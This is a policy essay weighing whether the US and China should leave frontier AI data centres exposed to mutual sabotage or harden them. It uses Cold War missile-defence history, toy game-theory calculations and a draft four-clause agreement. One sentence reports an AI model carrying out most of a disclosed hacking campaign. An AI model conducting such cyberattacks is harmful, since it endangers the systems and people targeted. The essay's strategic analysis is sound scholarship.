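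By the late 1990s, many conservatives thought missile defense technology was ready, and they worried about smaller states with missiles. President Clinton tried to amend the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but Russia refused. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002.

When Bush announced that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, he called Vladimir Putin a friend and did not accuse Russia of anything. He said that the greatest threats now came from terrorists and rogue states, according to his remarks as reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*. The formal notice gave the same reason. The United States therefore ended its agreement with Russia because it wanted protection against third parties.

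The United States stayed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for three decades, partly because few third parties had long-range missiles when it was signed in 1972. With AI, third parties would be a concern from the start. Officials asked to sign an exposure agreement today would already have the reason Bush gave for leaving the treaty, that it hindered defense against third parties.

The aftermath of the American withdrawal is more favourable to the proponents' case. Russia abandoned a treaty on offensive weapons in the same month that the withdrawal took effect. Two decades later, Krepon wrote, the United States still had no effective national defence against missiles. A state that left an agreement on bunkers might likewise remain vulnerable if drones and missiles kept improving.

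### Three ways in which AI is different

The government was Safeguard's only customer, and Congress saved money by closing it. AI projects belong mostly to private companies, which have invested heavily in them and sell access to the results. To keep such a project exposed, a government would have to tell a company not to protect its own property. The company could sue or lobby, and customers such as banks and hospitals would want to know why it had agreed to weak security.

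Local opposition would probably not help keep AI projects exposed either. When the Johnson administration planned missile defence sites near cities in the 1960s, residents objected that these "megaton magnets" would attract nuclear attack, and their protests helped to defeat the plan. With AI, the data centre itself attracts attack. Worried neighbours would ask for it to go elsewhere or be defended, and neither request would build support for exposure.

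Armed forces also increasingly depend on data centres. Fortune (2026) reports that David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, argued in May 2026 that nearly every military function relies on storing and processing data at great speed. According to The Washington Times (2026), the American military has used AI in combat against Iran. If the same machines train a frontier model and help to run wars, an attack meant to slow the model's development would look like the start of a war. A government could reduce this problem by keeping military computing on separate sites and exposing only the training sites. But a general who relied on the resulting model would still want the training sites guarded.

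The third difference is that a rival can steal from an exposed laboratory at any time without anyone noticing. Soviet missiles could destroy American cities, but the Soviet Union gained nothing from the cities' exposure unless there was a war. Officials who could tolerate a vulnerability that mattered only in a nuclear war may not tolerate one that a rival can exploit in peacetime.

### What governments are doing now

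The American government is moving towards protection. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) proposes high-security data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. These must resist attacks by "the most determined and capable nation-state actors" (quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*), a requirement very close to RAND's definition of SL5. The plan also includes a centre for sharing threat information across critical industries, according to Jones Day's *White House Releases Plan to Build US AI Infrastructure* (2025).

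Congress put some of this into law in December 2025, in the annual defence act (NDAA). *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the director of the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending advanced AI against theft and sabotage by hostile states. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to set physical and digital security requirements for companies that supply AI to the military. These requirements cover model weights, and the strictest must give protection similar to that of the government's national security systems.

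These laws have limited reach. The NSA's guidance is advisory, and the Pentagon's requirements apply only to AI its contractors supply to it. An American laboratory can still choose weak security for a model it never sells to the armed forces. But both laws name sabotage or tampering as something to prevent, while MAIM relies on sabotage to keep the peace.

Engineers are also making strong protection more practical. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. In August 2026, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presented an SL5 design that RAND researchers say operators could build now with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, joins some of them with hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check the most sensitive components.

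The design is for inference, or running a finished model. It would protect a superintelligent model after training, but the researchers do not propose using it to develop one. They accept limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on who can enter, so they recommend it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. These restrictions would make it hard to run a commercial service with millions of users.

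In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, responded the next month with proposals that included joint American and Chinese guidelines, research on verification and a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. It also wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting weights from theft and to test them in a government facility. So even a plan with serious proposals for restraint would protect the weights, and it would rely on verification for the visibility that MAIM would get from spying.

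Much less is public about how China protects its AI projects. In the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, Vogt and Kollars, two professors at the US Naval War College, observe that most Chinese data centres, like most American ones, will be inside the country's own borders. This protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. Their location reveals little about security inside the laboratories, where Arnold thinks China already has the advantage. American officials would therefore have to give up protections they can list while only estimating what China would give up in return.

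The table compares the main American measures and proposals with the narrow version of exposure. The broad version would conflict with nearly all of them, since they are mostly meant to keep out hostile states.

| Measure | Status | Compatible with the narrow version? |
|---|---|---|
| High-security data centres for military and intelligence use | White House plan, 2025 | Only if "attacks" excludes missiles and drones |
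| NSA guidance against theft and sabotage | Law, 2025 | Yes, if it stays with digital security |
| Security requirements for military AI contractors | Law, 2025 | Mostly, apart from some physical protection |
| SL5 data centres for running models | RAND design, 2026 | Mostly |
| Guidelines for protecting weights | IFP proposal, 2026 | Yes |

### The case for protection

The fullest argument for hardening is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from Gladstone AI, a company that advises the American government on AI risks. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and laboratory researchers. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. They argue that the United States has no lead until the laboratories are secure.

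Some interviewees described how a race might end. China notices that a laboratory is close to superintelligence, copies what it needs, quietly sabotages the laboratory's remaining work and gives the stolen technology to Chinese companies to finish. Proponents of MAIM expect sabotage to stop a bid for dominance, but in this scenario China uses it to win the race. These professionals were speculating, and nobody has shown that China plans to do this. Still, an official who found the scenario plausible would have a strong reason to reject the broad version, because the access that lets China restrain an American project would also let it take the project over.

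Harris and Harris want work on a new, secure data centre to begin early because some of its infrastructure takes years to build. Many components come from China and could contain hidden means of surveillance or sabotage. Harris and Harris also want the project to include operations that disrupt similar projects abroad.

In *America's Endangered AI* (2026), published in *Foreign Affairs*, Heiding and Inglis focus more on rules for industry. They cite a catalogue of more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024. They propose binding minimum controls on how private frontier laboratories store weights, train models and manage insiders' access. They also want Congress to designate AI as critical infrastructure, as does ARI (2026), an advocacy group, which argues that no company can defend the sector alone.

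Their boldest proposal is that Washington declare large-scale theft of AI technology a strategic attack. It would respond first with sanctions, export controls and prosecution, and could go on to disrupt the thief's infrastructure. The unnamed defender of MAIM took almost the opposite view, counting the theft of weights as a kind of maiming attack that states should keep possible. If the United States adopted the proposal, stealing weights, an early and supposedly mild step on the escalation ladder, could start a conflict.

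New American campuses will put enormous value in a few fixed places, such as an 11-gigawatt site in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana. After the Iranian strikes on data centres in the Gulf, Vogt and Kollars regard such places as key terrain, the military term for ground that gives an advantage to whoever holds it, and want commanders to plan how to defend them. They also report that developers are planning 67% of new American facilities in rural areas, where energy is cheaper. Developers are therefore already choosing the kind of remote sites that MAIM's proponents recommend to spare civilians, and military planners are asking how to protect those sites.

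Most of these writers work on security for a living, so they could be expected to want more of it. They also mostly take the race for granted. If hardening a project frightens a rival into attacking before the work is complete, the project may be no safer than before. The arguments for protection summarised here give that danger little weight. But the writers' views are fairly good evidence of the advice officials would get if they asked.

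### Yielding to a threat

A government that left its AI projects exposed would also have to justify the policy to voters. Many would see it as giving in to blackmail, because the government would be leaving its projects unprotected in response to a rival's threat to attack any that looked too dangerous and too well protected.

American presidents have faced this kind of accusation before. Lyndon Johnson approved a missile defence system in 1967, against his defence secretary's advice, partly because he feared that Republicans would accuse him of allowing an "ABM gap". Two years later, Nixon's adviser Patrick Buchanan suggested portraying Senator Edward Kennedy, who opposed the Safeguard missile defence system, as someone who would "leave America naked in a hostile world of powerful enemies". James Cameron's book *The Double Game*, which the Carnegie Endowment (2018) introduces, describes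 three presidents struggling to reconcile their convictions about the arms race with public demands.

The argument continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1998 the Heritage Foundation's *The ABM Treaty* called it "illogical" to suppose that leaving Americans open to missile attack made them safer. Heritage, a conservative think tank, had been working on missile defence since the early 1980s, and Bush eventually withdrew from the treaty, as it wanted. Only two senators had opposed the treaty in 1972, but it later gained determined opponents, and it could last only if every later president resisted them.

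Rehman and his RAND colleagues describe the threat to sabotage a rival's AI as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the coercion comes from the state that seeks total dominance. That may well be right about a state seeking dominance, but a president whose country denies seeking it couldn't accept the reply without admitting that the rival's threat was justified.

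All deterrence involves restraint under threat, but holding back from an attack is easier to defend in public than holding back from protecting one's own property. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the Cold War, partly because the Soviet Union could have destroyed it, and few Americans called that surrender. Leaving AI projects exposed would also become harder to defend after each break-in.

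A treaty would make restraint easier to justify. Nixon could show that Brezhnev had accepted the same limits, and a later president could say the same of China. But a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators could block it. Hendrycks and Khoja note that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty. That avoids the Senate vote, but it leaves the president without a matching Chinese commitment to cite in defense of American restraint.

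### Whether norms would adapt

Hendrycks and Khoja answer doubts about governments with a general expectation that security agencies will understand the stakes and that norms will change as the danger becomes clear. They point out that intelligence services need little excuse to spy on foreign AI projects, and that military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on data centres. Many American analysts already know the arguments about superintelligence, and Chinese analysts are probably just as alert. Norms can change too, since many people in 1930 would have found mutual assured destruction absurd.

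Much of this is convincing. Lawfare reports that the 2026 defence act created a committee of senior officials to forecast advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, and to assess what adversaries are doing. An establishment that does this is almost certainly aware of the stakes.

This argument shows that states would threaten their rivals' projects, but the same evidence suggests that they wouldn't leave their own exposed. The better an agency understands how valuable a superintelligent model could be, the more reason it has both to steal or sabotage a foreign one and to guard its own country's. The NSA's job includes both. IFP likewise wants intelligence agencies to learn more about foreign AI and to counter threats to American companies.

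The analogy with 1930 has the same gap. Governments got used to threatening each other's cities because they had the weapons and could not stop the other side's. They kept looking for a defence, and accepted limits on missile defences mainly when the results disappointed them. Norms did eventually adapt, since the Senate that split evenly over Safeguard in 1969 approved the ABM Treaty almost unanimously three years later. But by then senators had heard years of testimony that missile defence would not work. For AI to follow the same path, officials would probably have to lose faith in hardening, and so far their faith seems to be growing.

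Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that they object only to drastic hardening. Officials might accept that as a matter of timing, for example by improving security gradually and never during a crisis, but the project would still end up hardened.

### Exposure by default

The proponents' stronger reply is that nobody needs to accept exposure because it already exists. Hendrycks and Khoja think full protection would make a project much less competitive, so companies and governments that care about speed will leave gaps in their defences even without an agreement to do so.

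There is good evidence that a national security establishment might accept exposure to avoid slowing AI development. In the section of the defence act on military contractors, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to weigh the benefits of stricter security against the harm of slowing AI development. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company knew its security was weak but had more to fear from falling behind. He described this as his guess, and Harris and Harris report that others disagreed. Researchers who constantly change their software could not work under the restrictions in RAND's SL5 design, so a laboratory that adopted it might have to give up that way of working.

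The history of missile defence also supports the proponents. The Pentagon agreed to limit missile defence after Congress had declined to pay for it, so the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty largely committed the United States to a weakness it already had. Governments might one day make a similar commitment about AI projects that are already exposed.

A company and its government have different reasons to care about security. Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead of China, and strict security would slow a laboratory by 10%, or 1.2 months of progress a year. Suppose also that it would cut the chance of a Chinese theft that year from 40% to 10%, and that a theft would erase the lead. On average, security would then save the country 1.8 months of its lead and lose it 1.2, so the government should want it. But if a laboratory adopted strict security alone, an American competitor one month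 behind would overtake it within the year, so the laboratory would rather wait.

These numbers are invented, and a slowdown of more than 15% would reverse the government's conclusion, but they show why the default may not last. If the government imposed the same controls on every American laboratory, as Heiding and Inglis propose, none of them would lose ground to the others. The slowdown would still matter in the race with China, but so would preventing theft. Less burdensome security would also make the default less likely to last. A rival that relied on default exposure would therefore depend on Congress not acting and engineers not improving their designs.

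Physical exposure should last longer, since bunkers will probably stay slow and expensive to build. Laird gave up missile defence sites because Congress wasn't going to pay for them, and a defence secretary could promise not to build bunkers for much the same reason.

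## Whether hardening on both sides would be more stable

Theft, cheating and official reluctance all count against leaving AI projects exposed, but the alternative, in which states harden them, could still be worse. Strategists disagree about whether hardening would make a war over AI more likely or less, in large part because they explain the nuclear peace differently.

MAIM's proponents stress that neither superpower could protect its people from nuclear attack, and they think hardening a data centre would be dangerous in the same way that such protection would have been.

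Mazarr stresses that both superpowers had weapons that would survive a surprise attack, so neither could win by going first. He thinks MAIM does the opposite, because it relies on a constant threat of preemption to keep the peace. If he is right, exposed AI projects are like bombers parked in the open. In a crisis, an enemy would be tempted to attack them, and their owner would be tempted to use them before that happened.

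Both explanations can be true for nuclear weapons. First-strike stability needed vulnerable cities and weapons protected from attack, and a government could meet both conditions because its cities and missiles were separate. An AI project is harder to classify because it is both something its owner fears losing and the source of the threat to everyone else.

### City, silo and shield

Today a frontier data centre is mostly like a city, in that losing it would hurt a country but not stop it from retaliating, because the missiles and hackers it would use are somewhere else. If the United States disabled a Chinese project by surprise, China could disable an American one the next day. Neither side gains much by striking first, so leaving both sides' projects exposed is fairly stable.

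The situation changes once frontier models carry out cyberattacks, as Claude mostly did in the hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. If a state's best hackers are copies of its frontier model, and they all run in the same few data centres, an attack on those data centres also weakens its ability to retaliate. Hardening them would then make the situation safer, as hardening missile silos does, because it protects the means of retaliation.

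Closer to superintelligence, the same data centre might also produce a defence against retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects other analysts' fears that advanced AI might find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that lets nothing through. A rival with those fears will see a fortified data centre as protection for a coming first strike. The owner can't protect its own deterrent without also protecting the means to defeat its rival's, because both depend on the same chips.

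Some invented figures show how much the role matters. Suppose the project is a silo, and a state that strikes first in a crisis loses 20, a state that is struck first loses 60, and neither loses anything if nobody strikes. A state that expects an attack with probability p does better to strike first if 60p is more than 20, which means p is above one in three. If hardening cuts the victim's loss to 30, p has to exceed two in three. While the project is still a city, the other side will retaliate anyway, and a state that strikes first might lose 55. It would then need to be about 92% sure of an attack before it struck, even with both projects exposed.

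The broad version of exposure is also dangerous because a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems, as Rendall and colleagues warn. If each side has secretly prepared to disable the other's project, both may go into a crisis expecting to win. A saboteur also loses secret access to a network when the victim finds it or updates the software, so a saboteur who fears this has a reason to use the access early.

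### What happens to the state that comes second

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. The comparison depends on whether the losing side can retaliate.

In a simplified model, a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy with probability π, which is worth V to the attacker, and otherwise brings retaliation that does the attacker damage D. Striking is worthwhile only if πV > (1 − π)D, so V must exceed D(1 − π)/π. More destructive weapons raise this threshold by increasing D, and weapons that are hard to destroy raise it by reducing π.

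The model assumes that the winner of an AGI race dominates the loser completely, and that a state that waits does not reduce the risk of catastrophe because its rival carries on. If w is the chance of winning, V the value of winning, c the chance of catastrophe and D the damage it would do, racing is worth wV − cD and waiting is worth −cD. The expected damage is the same either way, so it gives neither state a reason to wait, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

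MAIM is meant to restore the restraint by threatening the racer's project, while mutual hardening is meant to ensure that the state that comes second can still retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks it could retaliate anyway. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI will not make a disarming strike possible against a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody could test such an attack under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks and change how it delivers its weapons.

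If Fearon is right, a state can lose the race and survive, which removes the strongest reason both for attacking a rival's project and for keeping it exposed. If he is wrong, hardening protects a project that might disarm a nuclear power. Leaders will have to act before they know whether he is right. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what decision-makers believe, so a government might attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible.

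### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr set out his alternative to MAIM in early 2026 and called it Resilient Equilibrium. It has four elements.

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington could make this official doctrine, be open about its own posture, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate anyone.
- The United States would learn as much as it could about AI progress abroad and about early signs of misuse or loss of control. Mazarr expects this to become more important than reporting on an adversary's armed forces.
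- It would keep investing in AI, and in applying AI, so that it never fell decisively behind.
- It would make both its AI industry and its society resilient. It would hide, disperse, harden and defend its AI infrastructure, build in spare capacity, protect critical services, train the population and prepare to operate while damaged.

Resilience is the central element, and it is meant to let the United States absorb an attack and retaliate in many ways, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

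Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. But they do at least talk. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that AI was on the agenda for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026. Hardening also makes a promise not to attack easier to believe, because a state gives up little by ruling out an attack that would fail.

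Hardening on both sides does not make states more likely to keep the more important promise, which is not to use superintelligence to dominate others. Proponents of MAIM doubt that any great power would rely on such a promise, and a state with a hardened project could break it at less risk. Mazarr answers that no single advance will give a state the power to dominate, so the stability of mutual hardening depends on whether he is right about how AI will progress.

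The elements also conflict if both countries adopt them. Each would hide and disperse its own infrastructure while trying to learn everything about the other's. The better each hides, the less the other knows, but Mazarr counts on good intelligence to prevent panic.

### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller also draw on the Cold War. They fear an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy, AGI Rideout, aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and to keep as many choices open as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it. The United States would make its AI ecosystem resilient, so that conflict would not disrupt its technological progress, and would develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as they changed.

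In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller divides the ways to avert an attack on an AI project into protection, threats of retaliation and positive inducements. Mazarr's plan combines the three, while Rideout relies mainly on protection. Unlike a threat of retaliation, protection such as a backup or a well-defended network works even against a saboteur whom nobody can identify.

Protection also has uses unrelated to war. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be core elements of a country's competitive AI strategy. Spare capacity built to cope with accidents and power cuts also gives some protection from attack. A rival may find such measures less alarming than a bunker, though it can't be sure what they are for.

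The two plans differ most in what a rival would see. Mazarr's includes a promise not to attack and a policy of restraint, so China would at least know how to interpret a hardened American project. If a state only built up its resilience, its rival would have to guess what the hardening meant.

### How slow progress has to be

Mazarr's plan depends heavily on gradual progress. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, over a longer period than some of its advocates predict, and unevenly across fields. He thinks biology and strategic decision-making are too complicated for intelligence alone to bring quick results, and somebody still has to validate discoveries and manufacture goods. If so, no single moment would offer absolute dominance, and no rival would face a last chance to prevent it. He accepts that the situation would be different if there were a single profound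 threshold.

Frelinger and Mueller intend Rideout to work whatever course AI takes. But it still requires time, because a country must develop and deploy countermeasures to new weapons before an adversary uses them. If AI research suddenly sped up tenfold, a resilience programme that had seemed comfortably ahead could fall behind within a few months.

Evidence from 2026 supports Mazarr's claim that AI turns into power slowly, but not his claim that AI improves slowly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concluded in August that a state with AGI would not automatically become dominant. It would have to apply AGI to particular tasks at a competitive cost, which could sometimes prove unworkable (CNAS, 2026). CNAS also found that, although AGI was rising on Beijing's list of priorities, it did not guide Chinese AI the way it guides Silicon Valley, which makes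 an early Chinese panic less likely.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also from August, does, however, find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automating AI research itself, though with less certainty about how much this would accelerate AI capabilities. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of AI improving AI may already be visible in the work of coding agents. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

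Uneven progress can also be fast. Mazarr predicted a chain of dangerous incidents involving AI, possibly beginning within months, and the break-in at Hugging Face and the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks fit that prediction well. But those incidents involved hacking, which doesn't require clinical trials or factories. If hacking advances faster than other fields, a state could gain the means to disrupt its rival's command systems years before its other advances were ready for use.

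So supporters of hardening can't count on the whole transition being slow. Hardening on both sides is more likely to be stable if the abilities that could disarm a nuclear power arrive slowly, which is roughly what Fearon expects, or if defenders get the same hacking tools as attackers early enough to repair their systems.

### Who would attack whom

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines whether AGI could tempt states into preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects its position to get worse. It develops a framework of variables that affect the risk and considers three scenarios. It concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the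 Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

This is awkward for MAIM, which is mostly about a state that is behind attacking the leader. The study suggests that the period after the leader has succeeded and before anyone else has caught up may be more dangerous. LawAI explains that the leader might be tempted to attack then, because a state with AGI might win any war, but only until its rivals had AGI too.

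Exposure would be most dangerous once one state had pulled ahead and had far better hackers than its rival. The leader could disable the rival's exposed project and be the only state with one, and the rival might no longer be able to do the same to the leader. A hardened second project would be harder to destroy, so the leader would gain less by attacking it. Proponents can reply that MAIM is supposed to stop any state from getting that far ahead, but if sabotage only delays the leader, some state may get there anyway.

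The finding rests on scenario analysis because no state has yet fought over AGI. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of the work, notes that leaders who don't understand AGI might feel strong pressure to act, but might also avoid taking great risks while the danger remains vague.

Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to expect restraint. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage may not work, and it is hard to imagine a strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centres over apparently harmless research. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a state might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

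According to Import AI (2025), the RAND study presents policy experts with a dilemma. Leaders who learn how powerful AI might become may be more willing to go to war over it, but keeping them ignorant is not a good policy. MAIM has the same problem, because its threats deter only leaders who take superintelligence seriously, and those leaders are also the most likely to carry out such threats.

Exercises suggest that such beliefs matter. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which a simulated national security adviser led participants through a crisis over AGI. Participants who believed that the first state to reach AGI would have a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive responses. In another game, Intelligence Rising, players run governments such as those of China and the United States. *Seeing the future of AI* (Axios, 2025) reports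 that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying its AI. MAIM predicts this pattern, while Burdette and Demelash consider the opposite likelier.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race mathematically as a series of games. Mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes matters worse. Root finds more room for cooperation when he adds dangers that both players share, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. Neither hardening nor exposure creates those dangers, but both players have to notice them before they can cooperate.

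### Hidden projects and visible ones

Hendrycks and Khoja want to turn states' impulse to sabotage threatening projects into a stable form of deterrence. On this view, if both sides harden their projects, the impulse remains, but states lose the information and the milder tools that might have kept it under control. A government that cannot see inside a rival's project has to guess what is happening there, and in a crisis it may assume the worst.

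States would also lose their leverage to demand inspections. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that civilian and military AI are often identical, so an inspector would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. No government will agree to that lightly, so states would need leverage to secure inspections.

But exposure also gives the owner a reason to refuse inspection. An inspector who learns what a data centre does, where its backups are and how its power supply works has also learned how to destroy it. An owner whose project would survive an attack has less to fear from letting inspectors in. Hardening therefore weakens the demand for inspection but also removes one objection to it, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

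The fear of panic is mainly a fear of secrecy, which a state can separate from protection:

| | Rivals can see what the project is doing | Rivals cannot see what it is doing |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals can disable the project** | The condition MAIM aims for | Rivals may attack on a guess |
| **Rivals cannot disable the project** | Less reason to panic, but no way to stop a bid for dominance | The hidden, hardened race that proponents fear |

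Mazarr recommends concealing infrastructure as well as hardening it, so his plan moves towards the worst cell of the table unless restraint and good intelligence make up for the secrecy. He could drop the concealment and keep the spare capacity. A dozen publicly known, well-separated sites would be hard to destroy at once, and a rival could still count them.

Exposure may not last either. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that developers will eventually be able to advance the frontier without big data centres. They do say that mutual deterrence has one advantage over a race, because it slows both sides down. Two hardened projects would not be slowed in this way unless their owners agreed to it.

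### While one side is still exposed

Even if the situation would be stable once both projects were hardened, a rival that sees its target being fortified may attack while it still can.

Suppose a state thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is seeking dominance, and that the rival's success would do the state 100 units of harm. An attack would stop an exposed project 90% of the time, but retaliation would do the state 30 units of harm. Attacking now would therefore leave the state 15 units better off, on average, than never attacking (0.9 × 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 15).

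If the rival stays exposed, the state can do better by waiting. Suppose it will know within a year whether the bid is real. It can then attack only if the bid is real, which is worth 0.5 × (0.9 × 100 − 30), or 30. But if the rival uses that year to harden, so that an attack would work only 20% of the time, attacking later would lose more than it gained. Waiting is then worth nothing, so the state attacks at once, even though the rival may be innocent. The best argument for exposure is that it gives the state time to find out.

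The answer changes with the assumptions:

| Case | Attack now | Wait, if the rival stays exposed | Wait, if the rival hardens | Effect of hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 15 | 30 | 0 | Provokes an immediate attack |
| An attack costs 50 | −5 | 20 | 0 | Prevents a possible attack |
| Dominance would do only 40 units of harm | −12 | 3 | 0 | Prevents a possible attack |

Attacking a nuclear power's hardened project could easily be dangerous enough to deter a rival. Hardening would then keep the peace, while exposure would lead to an attack whenever a bid for superintelligence turned out to be real. But a state that does not attack may have to live under the superintelligence it feared.

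The third case shows the value of hardening society, the less conspicuous half of Mazarr's plan. If protected power grids, hospitals and command systems limit what a hostile superintelligence could do, losing the race is less frightening and an early attack is no longer worthwhile. This protection doesn't make the country's own AI project any harder to stop. Taken far enough, though, it starts to resemble a shield over the whole country, and a rival might wonder what the country planned to do once it was protected.

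Inducements could help in the meantime. In the original case, the state values attacking immediately 15 units more than waiting, so a technology-sharing agreement or guaranteed visibility into the project would persuade it to wait if worth more than that. The benefits would have to start before the hardening did, because the state has no reason to believe promises of rewards that arrive after it has lost its leverage.

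The effect of hardening also depends on which side is more exposed now. If Chinese laboratories are already harder to penetrate than American ones, as Arnold thinks, the move to hardening on both sides is partly complete and the United States is behind. Better American security would then close a gap, at least in protection against spies and hackers, but China might still see it as the loss of an advantage it had come to rely on.

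The safest time to harden is while nobody expects superintelligence soon. With the original figures, a rival state is better off attacking immediately only if it puts the chance of a bid above one in three. A government that improves its security gradually, years before its rival's estimate gets that high, gives the rival no particular moment at which to strike. A laboratory that moved to SL5 only when it was close to automating its own research would cut off its rival's access when the rival was most afraid of what it was building.

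## Applying the tests to a draft agreement

The objections are easier to judge against specific wording. As an illustration, suppose that the United States and China sign an agreement with four clauses:

1. Neither state will bury a large training site or defend one with interceptors, jamming or the like.
2. Each state will protect its model weights to SL4.
3. Each state will declare where its large training sites are.
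4. Each state will admit the other's inspectors to those sites.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that no government has proposed. The draft follows the narrow version of exposure and adds inspectors. A site counts as large if it has more computing power than 100,000 H100s. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues consider sites of that size hard to hide because of their physical footprint and power draw.

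### The draft as written

On deterrence, clause 1 keeps large sites within reach of an attack and clause 3 gives the rival their locations. The rival therefore knows it could hit a site but not when it should, because no clause limits what a state may do inside its data centres. A laboratory could hand all its research over to AI systems without breaking the agreement, and a rival that attacked in response could not cite a violation. The agreement would be failing if inspectors reported fully automated research and the two governments could not agree whether anything was wrong.

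On theft, SL4 should keep out most attackers, but clause 2 doesn't specify whether it is a minimum or a maximum. If it is a minimum, either state can move to SL5 and shut out everyone, including its rival. If it is a maximum, both must remain vulnerable to the best operations of every capable state, including those that never signed. Nobody certifies the level, so two honest inspectors could reach different verdicts on the same laboratory. Repeated thefts from laboratories that had passed inspection would be a bad sign.

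The ban on bunkers works well against defection because bunkers are slow to build and easy to see. But inspectors go only where the owner has invited them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) once relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The chance of being caught at an undeclared site could be close to zero, which is too low to deter cheating. The best warning would be a gap between the chips a country has bought or made and the chips that inspectors count, but under the draft only the inspectors' count is collected.

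American officials would find much of this tolerable, since they would keep their weights protected and get a matching Chinese commitment. They would object more to leaving sites open to drones from third parties, and to letting foreign inspectors into buildings that may also be used for military work. They might sign anyway and then ask for exemptions, perhaps for anti-drone defences at one site and secrecy at another. Once the exemptions covered the frontier research sites, the agreement would have no practical effect.

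### A floor and a ceiling for security

Clause 2 could set both a minimum and a maximum level of security. According to Barnett and Scher (2025) in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, security would have to be strong enough to stop AI from spreading to non-state actors, but weak enough for countries to see and sabotage each other's projects. They pose this as a research question and offer no design.

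The minimum is fairly easy to write, but a maximum is very hard to enforce. An inspector can confirm that a laboratory has disconnected its most sensitive network from the internet. To enforce a maximum, the inspector would have to confirm that the laboratory had left some weakness unrepaired. Suppose an American laboratory discovers Chinese hackers on its network. If it repairs the flaw they used, it may exceed the maximum, and if it doesn't, other hackers can use it too. Barnett and Scher also ask whether repeated sabotage is viable, because the available methods may run out as each side strengthens its defences. If they ran out, the victim would have to keep providing new weaknesses to preserve the agreement.

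The condition is easier to meet if the two limits apply to different things. Weights would have minimum security requirements and no maximum, while buildings and power supplies would have a maximum level of physical protection. Inspectors would provide the visibility. This fits the rest of the research agenda, which treats visibility and the ability to sabotage as separate factors that states can adjust. The agenda cites the Treaty on Open Skies, under which countries allowed reconnaissance flights over one another's territory. The draft could also adopt Barnett and Scher's suggestion to ban data centres on submarines as well as in bunkers.

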